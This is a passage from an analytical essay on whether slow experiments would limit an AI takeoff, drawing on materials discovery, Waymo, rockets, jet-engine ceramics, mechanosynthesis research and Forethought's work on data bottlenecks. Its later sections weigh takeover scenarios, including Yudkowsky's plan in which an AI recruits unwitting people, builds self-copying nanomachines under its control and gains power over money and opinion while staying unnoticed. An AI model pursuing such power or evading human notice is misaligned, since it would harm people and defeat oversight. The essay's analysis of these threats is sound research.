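Chemists had already reported three of the first eight, and only three were entirely new compounds. (Three of the apparently random mixtures could also be the predicted crystals, because both arrangements fit the X-ray measurements equally well.)

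Eleven of the 34 compounds had passed three computer checks: a low predicted chance of random mixing, a low enough energy in one of the databases, and no vibration that would make the crystal fall apart. Eight of those 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. With this rule, a chemist could have made all eight by running 11 tests instead of 34. But the researchers found the rule by looking at the results, so it may work less well on new compounds.

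Earlier studies had very different success rates. One group made 15 of the 16 compounds it attempted, all from a single, well-understood chemical family. Another attempted 15 new sulphides and selenides and made none. How far thought can replace tests in chemistry therefore seems to depend on how much chemists already know about the compounds. GNoME mostly proposes compounds they know little about. In a public selection of 5,000 of its crystals, only 3.6 per cent use a combination of elements found in any compound catalogued since 1980, according to *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026). DeepMind chose that selection, so the full set may be less unusual.

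### What researchers say about their tools

For *Can Artificial Intelligence Accelerate Technological Progress?*, Nelson, Olugbade and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 American academics who use AI in manufacturing and materials research. They found the interviewees mainly through ten universities that publish a lot on the subject and two conferences in 2024. Most interviewees used models trained on the kind of data they work with, and only a few mentioned chatbots.

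Twenty-six said AI eased the trade-off between speed and accuracy in computer modelling, and eight said it replaced some experiments. One estimated that AI saved 30 to 50 per cent of the experiments or simulations needed to build a good model, but said the extra work of setting up the project cancelled out the saving. Nine said they had not yet saved any resources.

The most common complaint, which 24 of them raised, was about accuracy. The tools worked where there was plenty of data and became unreliable elsewhere, often without warning. One researcher described a simulation that ran normally for 500,000 steps until an atom shot off at kilometres per second, because the atoms had moved into an arrangement unlike anything in the training data. Another couldn't say whether his model would still work on a slightly different machine or material, though he could have given a definite answer for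 a model based on physics.

These are opinions from one group of users, and today's AI is much stronger. But if the saving of 30 to 50 per cent were typical, it would be modest. Ten six-week furnace tests in a row take 60 weeks, and halving the number of tests still leaves 30 weeks. One interviewee also worried that someone who makes five alloys instead of 100,000 can't stumble on an unexpected one among the rest.

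### Waymo's simulator

In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues against the idea that simulators could make up for scarce data. A simulation has to leave out most of the world, he says, and its builders need real data to learn what they can safely omit. His main example is the driverless taxi company Waymo, whose software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation by 2021. Waymo could make its simulator realistic only because it had the real miles to check it against. Lee wrote that the cars still had trouble with police officers directing traffic, because simulating an officer would mean simulating the officer's brain, and that they carried no passengers on freeways. He doubted that the software had become superhuman.

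Waymo has since improved a great deal. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and by February 2026 nearly 200 million. The company reports about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. By early 2026 it served six American metropolitan areas and offered passengers freeway trips in three of them.

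This undermines Lee's example more than his argument. Waymo improved while it collected at least 100 million more real miles, and outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from simulation. Real roads also kept producing surprises. In December 2025 a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo's software could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes first sent staff a request to confirm this. So many requests arrived at once that cars blocked streets while waiting for replies.

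Lee's argument needs one amendment, because the real data can come from somewhere else. In February 2026 Waymo announced a simulator built on Genie 3, a DeepMind model trained on large amounts of video. The simulator can produce scenes that Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as a tornado. A new developer could start from a model like Genie 3 instead of 20 million miles of its own driving, but would still have to check on real roads that the scenes were realistic.

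Some safety claims can be tested only by driving real miles, however good the simulator is. About 1.26 people die per 100 million miles driven in America. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do better, a company would need about 238 million miles without a single death. One car would take thousands of years to drive that far, but 10,000 cars driving in parallel, each covering 200 miles a day, would take four months.

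### Rockets

Lee's other example is a rocket that an AI designs by launching it in simulation. Simulating every atom is impossible, so the programmer has to decide what to include, which requires knowing how rockets fail. If she already knew that fuel sloshing in a tank could push a rocket off course, she could simply design the tank to prevent it.

A simulator can produce failures that its programmer never thought of. If it contains the equations for moving liquids, it can show fuel sloshing whether or not she expected it. But a simulation can include the right physics and still mislead. Before the second flight of SpaceX's Falcon 1 rocket in March 2007, simulations indicated that the control system would damp any sloshing. In flight, the two stages bumped as they separated, and the upper stage then swung hard to get back on course. The simulations hadn't included those events, and the sloshing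 grew until the rocket lost control.

The third flight of SpaceX's Falcon 1, in August 2008, failed because a new engine kept producing a little thrust after shutdown, which drove the lower stage into the upper one. Ground tests had missed this because the leftover pressure in the engine was lower than air pressure at ground level, so the thrust appeared only in near-vacuum. SpaceX fixed the problem by waiting longer between shutdown and separation. The fourth flight reached orbit eight weeks after the third failed.

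Each failure revealed something that the engineers could have calculated beforehand if they had thought to do so. A better reasoner might have thought of it and saved two launches. The Space Shuttle is a precedent for needing very few test launches, since it carried two astronauts on its first trip to orbit in 1981. But NASA had tested the engines and other parts on the ground for years, so it had replaced launches mainly with other tests.

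### Robots that practise in simulation

Simulation works best for machines whose physics engineers already know well. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube, using about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The simulator varied the cube's size, the friction and other details so that the real cube would fall within the range of cubes and conditions in training. The real hand solved the cube 60 per cent of the time from simpler scrambles but 20 per cent from the hardest ones.

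Later results were stronger. In 2023 a University of Zurich drone trained in simulation won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its designers had first used data from real flights to correct the simulator's errors. Many robots now also learn to walk in simulation and then walk on real ground with little further training.

Handling objects is harder to simulate, because cloth, cables and food bend and slip in ways that are difficult to model. Companies that train robots for this work have been paying for real data. Physical Intelligence used about 10,000 hours of robot data for a model it released in 2024, and in November 2025 Generalist AI said it had 270,000 hours of real-world handling data. This spending suggests that simulation cannot supply the same data. But the delay from collecting it could be short, since 10,000 people or robots working at once could record 270,000 hours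 in 27 hours.

### One material, from the laboratory to the jet engine

David Rotman of *MIT Technology Review*, quoted by MIT News, writes that new companies running AI-driven laboratories could, if they succeed, shorten the discovery of materials "from decades to a few years or less". Somebody would still have to learn to make a new material reliably and find out how long it lasts before it could be put to use.

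Jet engines now contain a silicon carbide ceramic reinforced with fibres of the same material so that it doesn't shatter. It weighs about a third as much as the metal alloys it replaces and tolerates more heat. The Japanese chemist Seishi Yajima reported how to make the fibres in 1975, and a Japanese company was selling them by the early 1980s. General Electric began working on the composite in the 1980s.

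In dry air, silicon carbide grows a thin layer of glass that protects it. But burning fuel produces steam, which slowly turns the glass into gas and wears the part away. When engineers put uncoated combustion liners into a working industrial turbine in the late 1990s, the liners were badly worn after about 5,000 hours. Coated liners lasted almost 14,000 hours. General Electric then ran parts in a power-station turbine for more than 5,000 hours.

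The LEAP, the first jet engine designed to use the composite in its hot turbine section, ran in September 2013. Regulators certified it in November 2015, and it carried its first paying passengers in August 2016, 41 years after Yajima's report. The makers delivered 77 engines that year and 1,736 in 2019. Each engine contains 18 of the ceramic parts, so production rose from about 1,400 a year to 31,000.

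Only some of these 41 years support the claim that experiments slow technology down:

| Delay | Is it a sample cost? |
|---|---|
| Endurance tests | Yes |
| Learning to make the fibres and parts reliably | Mostly |
| Certification | The tests are; the paperwork and queues aren't |
| Building factories and supply chains | No, except for what early production teaches |
| Waiting for funding and for a suitable new engine | No |

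The three long turbine tests would take 24,000 hours, or 1,000 days, if run one after another, which is about 7 per cent of the 41 years. The full share of time spent on experiments must be higher, because there were also thousands of smaller experiments on fibres, coatings and furnaces, but nobody has added those up. An AI that could do without regulators, investors and airlines might therefore finish in far less than 41 years, though probably not in a few months unless it found a shorter endurance test.

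Building factories could slow a takeoff even if experiments didn't, because pouring concrete and installing furnaces takes time however much the builder already knows. The length of the delay would depend on how many parts the AI needs. An airline fleet needs tens of thousands, while a single working engine needs 18.

The tests before 2016 missed a fault that appeared in late 2017, when the protective coating began to flake off inside some engines in airline service. The makers had to replace parts in hundreds of engines, and the permanent fix began to reach customers about eight months later, in June 2018. The engines could fly in the meantime because the flaking only opened a gap that leaked hot gas. An AI in a hurry could likewise use a new machine before it had finished testing it, as long as it could survive and repair the faults it had missed.

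## Molecular nanotechnology as the test case

The jet-engine ceramic took 41 years partly because its makers had to build factories and run tests that lasted thousands of hours. Molecular nanotechnology is the main counterexample to the argument that experiments would slow a takeoff, because it might need few factories and little testing. If an AI could work out from known physics how to build a machine that places atoms precisely and can copy itself, it would have to get only one such machine working, and the copies could replace an industrial build-up.

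Bacteria show how quickly repeated copying can produce a large mass. One bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so growing a kilogram from it takes 50 doublings. With unlimited food and a doubling every 20 minutes, that takes 17 hours. A machine that needed a day to copy itself would take 50 days to complete the same number of doublings.

Copying also needs materials. The essay *grey goo is unlikely* points out that a shortage of iron often limits algae and bacteria, and that a machine built mostly from something rare would struggle to multiply outside a controlled environment. Carbon is much easier to find. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which the researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s, describes a desktop factory that would need mainly gases such as propane or acetylene, plus electricity and cooling. Nobody has built one, so the question is how many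 samples an AI would need to get the first machine working.

### Drexler's proposal

The American engineer Eric Drexler popularised molecular nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out much of the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. Drexler proposed *positional assembly*, in which a machine holds a reactive molecule and presses it against one chosen spot. He expected engineers to make the first such machines from proteins, and later ones with gears, bearings and arms of diamond-like carbon that would work in a vacuum.

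He chose stiff materials because heat makes every part wobble. If a part has stiffness s, its typical wobble in one direction is

σ = √(kT/s).

At room temperature, thermal vibration typically displaces the tip of an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart. The arm would miss its target by more than 0.1 nanometres about once in a million tries. With half the stiffness, it would miss by that much about once in 2,000 tries.

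Stiff parts also allow simpler models. As long as no bonds form or break, a designer can treat the atoms of a gear as balls joined by springs, without calculating what the electrons do. Drexler added wide safety margins, for example by assuming that a single broken bond would ruin a component. But these models don't cover what happens when a tool makes or breaks a bond, because the result depends on what the electrons do.

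Drexler also expected engineers to "design ahead", finishing designs on computers before anybody could build them. A stock of designs would then be ready when the first assembler worked, which is one reason to think the change could be abrupt.

### What exploratory engineering can establish

Drexler calls this kind of work exploratory engineering. An exploratory engineer tries to show only that some machine of a given kind would work if somebody built it, whereas an ordinary engineer has to design something that a factory can make now and that customers will prefer to rival products. The exploratory engineer can leave out any part she doesn't understand and assume the worst about whatever she can't calculate. For example, if her pump still works with ten times the expected friction, she doesn't need to know the friction precisely.

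Done well, such a study gives a lower limit on what is possible, but not a date, a cost, or a way to get from present tools to the machine. It also can't rule out a failure that the designer never thought of, such as steam wearing away uncoated silicon carbide in turbines. Nobody has built the diamond gears and bearings in *Nanosystems*, so nobody knows whether Drexler's margins were wide enough.

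Epoch AI mentions a more ambitious example, in which Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg took a 1980s design for a self-copying space probe, added a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to settle the whole reachable universe. Epoch AI thinks researchers could learn something about superintelligence by adding human-level AI workers to such studies. It argues that if a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too. Researchers could reach that conclusion without modeling a superintelligence, but they would have to estimate how long the billion experts would need.

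### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, thought Drexler's machines could not work. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an essay from a cryonics newsletter, summarises his two objections. The "fat fingers" problem is that a reaction involves too many atoms for a machine to control them all at once. The "sticky fingers" problem is that a tool has to bond to its load and may then be unable to release it. Drexler replied that his machines would position one reactive group and its surroundings would steer the reaction, so they would not need a finger for each atom.

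The two men published their last exchange in 2003. Both knew the chemical literature but reached opposite conclusions, which suggests that existing data didn't settle the matter, at least for human readers. The relevant experiments had barely begun. That year, researchers in Japan used purely mechanical force to pull a chosen silicon atom out of a surface and put one back.

### Calculating the reactions

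Freitas and Merkle tried to settle the matter by calculation. Their paper *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2008) proposes nine molecular tools for building diamond from simple gases. It sets out 65 reaction sequences with 328 steps, which also cover making and recharging the tools, and analyses 354 ways the steps could go wrong. The study took about 100,000 processor-hours. The OMol25 collection of molecular calculations took 66,000 times as many, so computing was not the main expense even in 2008.

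The calculations used DFT with a hybrid functional and modeled the tools and the diamond as small clusters of atoms. Freitas and Merkle expected the reactions to be highly reliable at 80 K (−193°C) but only moderately reliable at room temperature. Cooling increases the advantage of the reaction with the lower energy barrier, so it helps only if the calculation identifies that reaction correctly. If the intended reaction's calculated barrier is 3 kcal/mol lower than its closest competitor's, it should happen about 150 times as often at room temperature and about 160 million times as often at 80 K. But if the calculation overstates this difference by 4 kcal/mol, the competing reaction has the lower barrier, and at 80 K it happens about 540 times as often as the intended one.

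titotal's *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) looks closely at one of the group's earlier papers. (The title refers to Yudkowsky's name for hypothetical self-copying machines made of diamond-like material.) The paper simulated a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and then pulls away. The pair bonds to the surface easily, but it is still bonded to the tool, and it takes less energy to tear it off the surface again than to leave it behind. In the simulations, a tool with germanium atoms at its tip failed to leave the pair behind four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. Two of the tools would also fuse if they touched.

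A later paper claimed that the germanium tool worked every time in a better simulation. titotal found this hard to believe, but a commenter replied that the vibration of the atoms might explain it. The earlier simulation had given a success rate of 20 per cent, and nobody had a measurement to show which result was more accurate.

### Placing atoms in the laboratory

Only one experimental group joined the Nanofactory Collaboration. The group's leader was Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had written a detailed critique of Drexler's ideas in 2004. His team gave up on diamond after ten months. Imaging the atoms on a diamond surface was extremely hard, and without an image, nobody could tell whether a tool had placed anything. The team switched to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch. The Collaboration had planned to have large numbers of tools working in parallel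 by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030.

CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose papers Freitas and Merkle have co-authored, has since gone much further with silicon. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures the current between them. The operator seldom knows exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip, so can't rely on it as a chemical tool. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, solved this problem by replacing the tip with a flat piece of silicon and scattering tall, identical molecules on the surface opposite. Each molecule can be used to image the silicon and can also react with it. If one molecule is used up, the operator moves to another and images the same spot again.

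To remove a hydrogen atom, the team took a protective iodine atom off a molecule, lined the molecule up with the target, switched off the voltage and brought the two surfaces together in steps of 0.05 nanometres until the picture changed. Two papers from 2026 extend the method to carbon and silicon atoms: Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, and Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*. Together the three papers report these success rates:

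| Operation | Silicon surface | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | Hydrogen-coated | 27 of 28 |
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | Hydrogen-coated, with a prepared gap | 184 of 197 |
| Place a second pair beside it | Same | 71 of 73 |
| Lengthen one pair to a chain of four | Same | 45 of 49 |
| Lengthen the other pair | Same | 27 of 32 |
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | Bare | 107 of 197 |
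| Remove one silicon atom with a redesigned tool | Bare | 163 of 163 |

All but 100 of the last row's operations took place at about 4 K, and those 100 at 77 K.

titotal wrote in 2023 that placing even one carbon pair had turned out to be too hard, and guessed that molecular nanotechnology would take at least 60 more years at the current pace, if it ever came. CBN's results have overtaken the first of these statements, though on silicon and not on diamond. He had himself suggested that the earlier researchers might have got something useful by studying silicon too.

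Biostasis concludes that fat and sticky fingers are design problems in these limited systems, not laws of nature. That seems right, although Biostasis is a cryonics newsletter, and cryonicists have a stake in the answer because they hope nanotechnology will one day repair frozen patients. CBN also has a stake because it has filed patents, and it keeps its data private, so other laboratories still need to repeat the work.

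### When calculation was enough

The experiments also show when a designer could have relied on theory. When the tool pulls away after touching the silicon, either its bond to the carbon breaks, leaving the carbon behind, or the carbon's new bond to the silicon breaks. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the tool's bond was slightly stronger, by 1.4 kcal/mol, yet it was nearly always the one that broke. A fuller simulation of the tool's motion gave the right result, but they published it with the experiments, so the match doesn't show that they could have relied on the simulation alone.

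On bare silicon, Blue and colleagues calculated a difference of only 0.7 kcal/mol between the same two bonds, and said this made the product hard to predict. The tool left its carbon behind about half the time, and in many other cases it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface.

They then wanted a tool that would always remove silicon. They replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with a carbon atom, which strengthened the bond by about 6 kcal/mol, and predicted that the tool would now keep its carbon and take the silicon. It did so every time, though they had also shortened the molecule's legs, which may have helped. The prediction worked because its margin was much larger than the likely error of the calculation. Exploratory engineering relies on such margins, so it works only for steps where the designer can find a reaction that has one.

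### From a bond to a machine

The four carbon steps in the table had success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent, so about 70 per cent of attempts would get through all four. Building a machine takes far more steps. At 93 per cent per step, a run of 100 steps would succeed about once in 1,400 attempts. *Nanosystems* contains a design for a robot arm with about four million atoms. Placing them two at a time would take two million steps, and a 7 per cent failure rate would mean about 140,000 mistakes.

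A builder who inspects the site after each step can correct some mistakes. Blue and colleagues, for example, found and removed a stray silicon atom that one operation had left on the surface. But correction takes time, and some errors may block the repair tool. Even without errors, a single microscope performing one operation a minute would need almost four years to place four million atoms. A hundred microscopes could make separate parts in two weeks, but somebody would still have to join them.

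Proving that a step is reliable also takes many samples. If a tool works 100 times out of 100, its true failure rate could still be 3 or 4 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in a million operations, an engineer needs about three million without a failure.

The work so far has been slow. *Le ministre Bains annonce un investissement qui positionnera le Canada* (Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada, 2019) announced government money for CBN in July 2019, more than six years before the first paper on the inverted microscope. Much of that time presumably went on building equipment and making new molecules. A cleverer team might have made fewer false starts, but it would still have needed a microscope that works at 4 K.

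### Starting from proteins and DNA

Living cells already build with molecules. A ribosome, the machine that makes proteins, reads genetic instructions and joins amino acids in the right order, about 20 a second in bacteria. Drexler originally planned to use such machinery to build stiffer machinery.

Designing with DNA needs little new data, because DNA strands pair by simple rules. In 2006 Paul Rothemund wrote a program that chose about 200 short strands to fold a long strand from a virus into a star, a smiling face and other shapes. He mixed the strands and cooled them, and the shapes formed in under two hours. In 2018 researchers in Munich used electric fields to steer a DNA arm 25 nanometres long. AI can also design proteins that stick to a chosen target, often with only one round of testing.

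Building something stiff with these parts is harder. By Drexler's formula, an arm with a ten-thousandth of the stiffness wobbles 100 times as much. At room temperature that is about 2 nanometres, more than ten times the distance between atoms in diamond. Proteins and DNA normally work in water, whereas CBN's exposed carbon would probably react with the first water molecule it touched. titotal asks why a wobbly biological arm would hold a tool better than a precise microscope does. *Nanosystems* suggests passing through several intermediate materials, each stiffer than the last, but nobody has demonstrated the whole sequence.

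### Yudkowsky's chain

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky used nanotechnology to argue that an AI would not need human industry. In his scenario, the AI designs proteins that assemble themselves into a simple factory, the factory builds stronger machinery, and that machinery makes products that copy themselves and follow the AI's instructions. He chose this example because he thought studies such as Drexler's had already shown what was physically possible. He called it a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence would presumably find something better.

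Each stage has to work with little testing, which is the requirement that matters for the argument about experiments. Yudkowsky noted that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and said he heard this less often after AlphaFold. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 measured structures. CBN's three papers report success rates for only 739 mechanical operations, all on silicon.

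titotal went through the scenario step by step in an earlier essay, which grew out of his work on band gaps. For each step he asked whether an AI could succeed within a few tries and with almost no experiments:

| Step | His guess |
|---|---|
| Get help from people who don't know the plan | Easy |
| Design proteins that form a working factory | Unlikely |
| Use that factory to build the next one | Not without mistakes, but they would cost little |
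| Make products that work as intended | Probably not |
| Make them work everywhere at once | Probably not |

His main technical doubt was about the protein factory. Predicting a protein's shape is much easier than predicting how a whole machine of proteins will respond to signals from outside. If those signals are electrical, the designer also has to calculate electronic properties, which brings back the errors of quantum chemistry. She would then be feeding the output of one uncertain model into another. He thought there was a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one step is impossible without substantial testing, but stressed that his judgements of the steps were guesses.

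If the five steps are independent and equally likely to work, the arithmetic is simple:

| Chance that each step works | Chance that all five work |
|---|---|
| 99% | 95% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 75% | 24% |
| 50% | 3% |

An overall chance of 1 per cent corresponds to about 40 per cent for each step. So titotal doesn't have to think every step is nearly impossible, but Yudkowsky needs high confidence in each one.

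### Replies to the arithmetic

The AI could retry failed steps. If each try has a 50 per cent chance of success and the AI gets three independent tries per step, it completes a given step 87.5 per cent of the time and all five steps 51 per cent of the time, up from 3 per cent with one try per step. But each retry requires another sample. With no limit on tries, the AI needs ten on average to complete all five steps. If each try takes two weeks, the project takes about 20 weeks on average, instead of ten without failures. That may still count as a fast takeoff. titotal accepts that an AI could run experiments, but argues that doing so would take more time and give people more chances to notice.

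The steps may also succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the AI has a good method for predicting what molecules do. Each step works 95 per cent of the time with a good method and 5 per cent of the time with a bad one. The average chance per step is still 50 per cent, but all five steps now work 39 per cent of the time. Three tries at each step raise this only to about 50 per cent, because an AI with a bad method keeps making the same kind of mistake until it learns a better method from an experiment.

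Another reply is that the AI could take a different route. Ten independent plans, each with a 3 per cent chance, would give about a 26 per cent chance that at least one works. Real plans would share many weak points, so the true figure would be lower.

Commenters on titotal's essay disagreed about how much the failure of one plan matters. Some said Yudkowsky gave it only as an illustration, so refuting it hardly affects his claim that a superintelligence would find some way to act on the physical world. Others replied that people usually pick their best example, so its failure should lower confidence in the claim at least a little. The second group has the better argument, but the drop could be small.

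### A billion years to think

An online debate about nanotechnology produced a thought experiment that separates thinking from testing. In it, 10,000 of the best engineers have perfect memories and a billion years to think. They can use 10³⁰ computer operations in total but can't run any new experiments that would help. The person who proposed it gave them perhaps a 40 per cent chance of designing molecular nanotechnology that works the first time. Another participant firmly disagreed that they could do it, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers he was holding up behind his back.

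The fingers are a poor comparison for some of the work, because the laws of physics determine what a tool will do to a given arrangement of atoms, whereas nothing the engineers know would reveal the number of fingers. The engineers also have plenty of computing power to simulate small reactions. Freitas and Merkle's study used roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, assuming one for each tick of a one-gigahertz processor. Even if a much more accurate method took a million times as many, repeating the study with it would use less than a millionth of the engineers' computing allowance.

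The comparison works better for facts about particular equipment. The engineers cannot learn by thought alone whether a vacuum chamber has a leak, or where the defects are on a piece of silicon. They could design machines that tolerate many such defects, or measure them and adjust. But they can prepare only for problems they can imagine or calculate, and a whole machine has too many electrons for an exact calculation. With a billion years, they could find many more of the possible failures than human engineers do, but they would have no way to know when they had found them all.

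### Where new data are needed

Existing knowledge may be enough for some parts of the project:

| Part | Are new experiments necessary? |
|---|---|
| Showing that stiff gears and arms could work once built | Perhaps not, if the margins are wide |
| Choosing between reactions whose energies differ by 5 kcal/mol or more | Often not |
| Choosing between reactions whose energies differ by 1 kcal/mol | Yes, unless the designer can avoid them |
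| Getting from proteins in water to stiff machinery | Very probably |
| Showing that a step fails less than once in a million times | Yes |
| Finding the faults in actual equipment | Yes, but cheap sensors may be enough |

Testing this technology could take less time than testing a turbine disc, even though both need new data, because many tests on a few atoms have no built-in wait of 1,000 hours. At one operation a minute, three million reliability tests would take a single microscope almost six years, but a thousand microscopes could finish them in about two days. An AI would first have to obtain that many microscopes, all able to work close to absolute zero. If it got a fast, stiff arm working, testing could speed up enormously, since at the same speed an arm 100 nanometres long moves through its own length ten million times as often as an arm one metre long. The slowest tests would therefore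 come before the first such machine, while the AI still depends on equipment that people have built.

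## What forecasters conclude, and takeoff that needs no new matter

An AI that improved only its own software would need no microscopes, furnaces or new materials, because its experiments would be computer runs. A shortage of chips might slow those runs, but the time it takes to test an alloy would not affect them. Ben had this route in mind when he and Anna disagreed about the takeoff.

### What software alone could do

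In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes roughly what such an AI could do. He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It has no body but can do anything a person can do through a computer, including writing programs, ordering materials, giving people instructions and controlling existing laboratory equipment.

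Some of these abilities have begun to appear. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that AI systems have started proving theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove. He adds that one model was so good at hacking that the US government temporarily restricted its export.

An AI could gain a great deal of power over computers, money and people's opinions before anyone tested a new material. It would still depend on people to run the power stations and replace broken chips. The cost of chemistry experiments therefore need not delay a takeoff that ends when AI outthinks everyone, though it could delay one that ends when AI does nearly all the world's work.

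### Running out of data

A software explosion might also run short of data to learn from. In September 2026, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published a detailed attempt to work out how much this would matter, *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*.

It distinguishes three types of data that an AI might lack. Suppose an AI is learning to build financial models in a spreadsheet. It might need more examples like those it has, or higher-quality examples made by better analysts. Or it might lack coverage, for instance because it has seen only finished spreadsheets and never the steps an analyst takes to build one.

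Forethought also divides AI progress into three phases: companies build AI that matches people at AI research, that AI improves itself inside a data centre, and the improved AI learns the economy's other jobs. It thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the start of this process, because few records show how good researchers decide what to try.

According to the paper, the quantity of data probably won't be a problem once the explosion has begun. Better algorithms can reach the same ability with less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Coverage is a harder problem. Today's models learned about the transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of human-written posts, tutorials and programs. If AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written about it, and the AI may understand its own invention less well than the transformer. Data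 quality also becomes harder to improve once AI surpasses the best human experts, because it has nobody better to copy.

Forethought argues that these problems would slow the explosion, but that it would still accelerate. Suppose four successive improvements would have taken 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 9, 4.5 and 2.25 months. The total rises from 22.5 months to about 34, but each step still takes half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if shortages of data made the explosion take more than twice as long.

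A physical test would add a fixed wait instead of a percentage. If each improvement also needed one 1,000-hour furnace test, the four steps would take about 13.4, 7.4, 4.4 and 2.9 months, and no later step could take less than about six weeks. The argument therefore works only while the AI needs nothing slow from outside the data centre.

It also leaves out computing power. Some algorithmic improvements work only in larger training runs, and the stock of chips hardly grows during a software explosion. Forethought concedes that this constraint could "very plausibly block" the explosion, but counts it as a shortage of computing power rather than data.

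### From digital tasks to physical ones

After the explosion, the AI would be extremely good at AI research but might know little about jobs like plumbing. Forethought expects it to learn such jobs from as few examples as a person needs, or fewer, because the explosion would have produced a much better learning algorithm. AI companies could develop the algorithm on programming and mathematics, then test it on video games, accounting software and a few physical tasks. They would keep revising it until it learned all the test tasks quickly.

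Sceptics object that AI trained on one kind of task often does badly on another. The reply is that this is true of trained models but much less true of the methods used to train them. AlphaZero's training method produced one model that plays chess and another that plays Go, though neither model can play the other game. The transformer, which researchers designed for text, also works for images, sounds and controlling robots. Similarly, people now do string theory with brains that evolved on the savannah.

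These examples show that a learning method can work in a new field, but they are weaker evidence about how much data it needs there. AlphaZero needed millions of practice games. Transformers can control robots, but robotics companies still collect hundreds of thousands of hours of data on handling objects to train them. The human brain is the strongest example, because evolution didn't prepare it for algebra. But people learned to handle objects long before they learned algebra, and an AI would have to learn these skills in the opposite order.

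Forethought is also unsure how much less training data language models need than they used to, so it doesn't rely on better training alone. The AI might learn on the job without retraining, generate its own practice material from a few real examples, or use a kind of learning that nobody has invented yet.

### Three hundred years of recordings

Even an AI that learned as efficiently as a person would need data to learn from. Forethought suggests that for each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months. That would record about 333 years of work per job, or nearly 700,000 hours at 40 hours a week.

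If the AI learned as well as an apprentice, 333 years of recordings would be plenty for most jobs, since an electrician can qualify in a few years. But the recordings would come in 1,000 pieces, none longer than four months, so none would show a fruit grower both pruning her trees in January and picking the apples in September. Combining a recording of one grower's pruning with a recording of another's harvest wouldn't show how the cuts affected the crop.

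An AI can also learn from recordings only what people already know how to do. It could learn from recordings of 1,000 metallurgists how to melt the ingredients, load the furnace and measure the bar, but not how long an alloy lasts if nobody has tested it. The metallurgists might test new alloys while the cameras ran. With one furnace each, they could finish 2,000 tests of 1,000 hours in four months, but the AI would have to wait as long as they did for the results.

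Companies may also refuse to hand over recordings that contain their trade secrets. Forethought thinks AI companies could pay very high prices for the recordings, or train a separate AI for each company, to be used only there. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion. That would be an enormous change, but the estimate covers existing jobs, all of which AI could take over without learning anything new about materials such as alloys.

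### Why others expect a longer delay

In July 2026, two months before Forethought's essay, the journalism site Transformer published *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, which collects the views of several people who expect data to matter more.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, doubts that even AI research could be automated so quickly. He says that much of the knowledge required exists only in the heads of researchers and chip makers, or depends on studies nobody has run. Even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and explained the job aloud, Reed suspects that AI companies would need months of recordings, that their first attempt to use them would fail, and that learning to use them properly would take longer still. He thinks such delays could lengthen the takeoff by several years.

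Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for AI companies. He told Transformer that his work depends on a small number of experts, and that recordings of people at work are too unstructured for current training methods. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to need huge numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. Both objections are based on how AI learns now, whereas Forethought's case depends on a much better way of learning.

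Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, points out that a teenager needs only about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, far less than Waymo's cars needed. The comparison is a little unfair, because the teenager has already spent 16 years watching how people and objects move. But an AI could get some of that background from video.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also use driverless cars as an example. Developers couldn't let the cars learn by crashing, so progress took decades, while AlphaZero needed only hours. A better learning algorithm would need fewer trials but wouldn't make each trial safer. An AI that didn't care about accidents could go faster, at least until people stopped it. Even with a better algorithm, somebody would still have to run Reed's missing studies.

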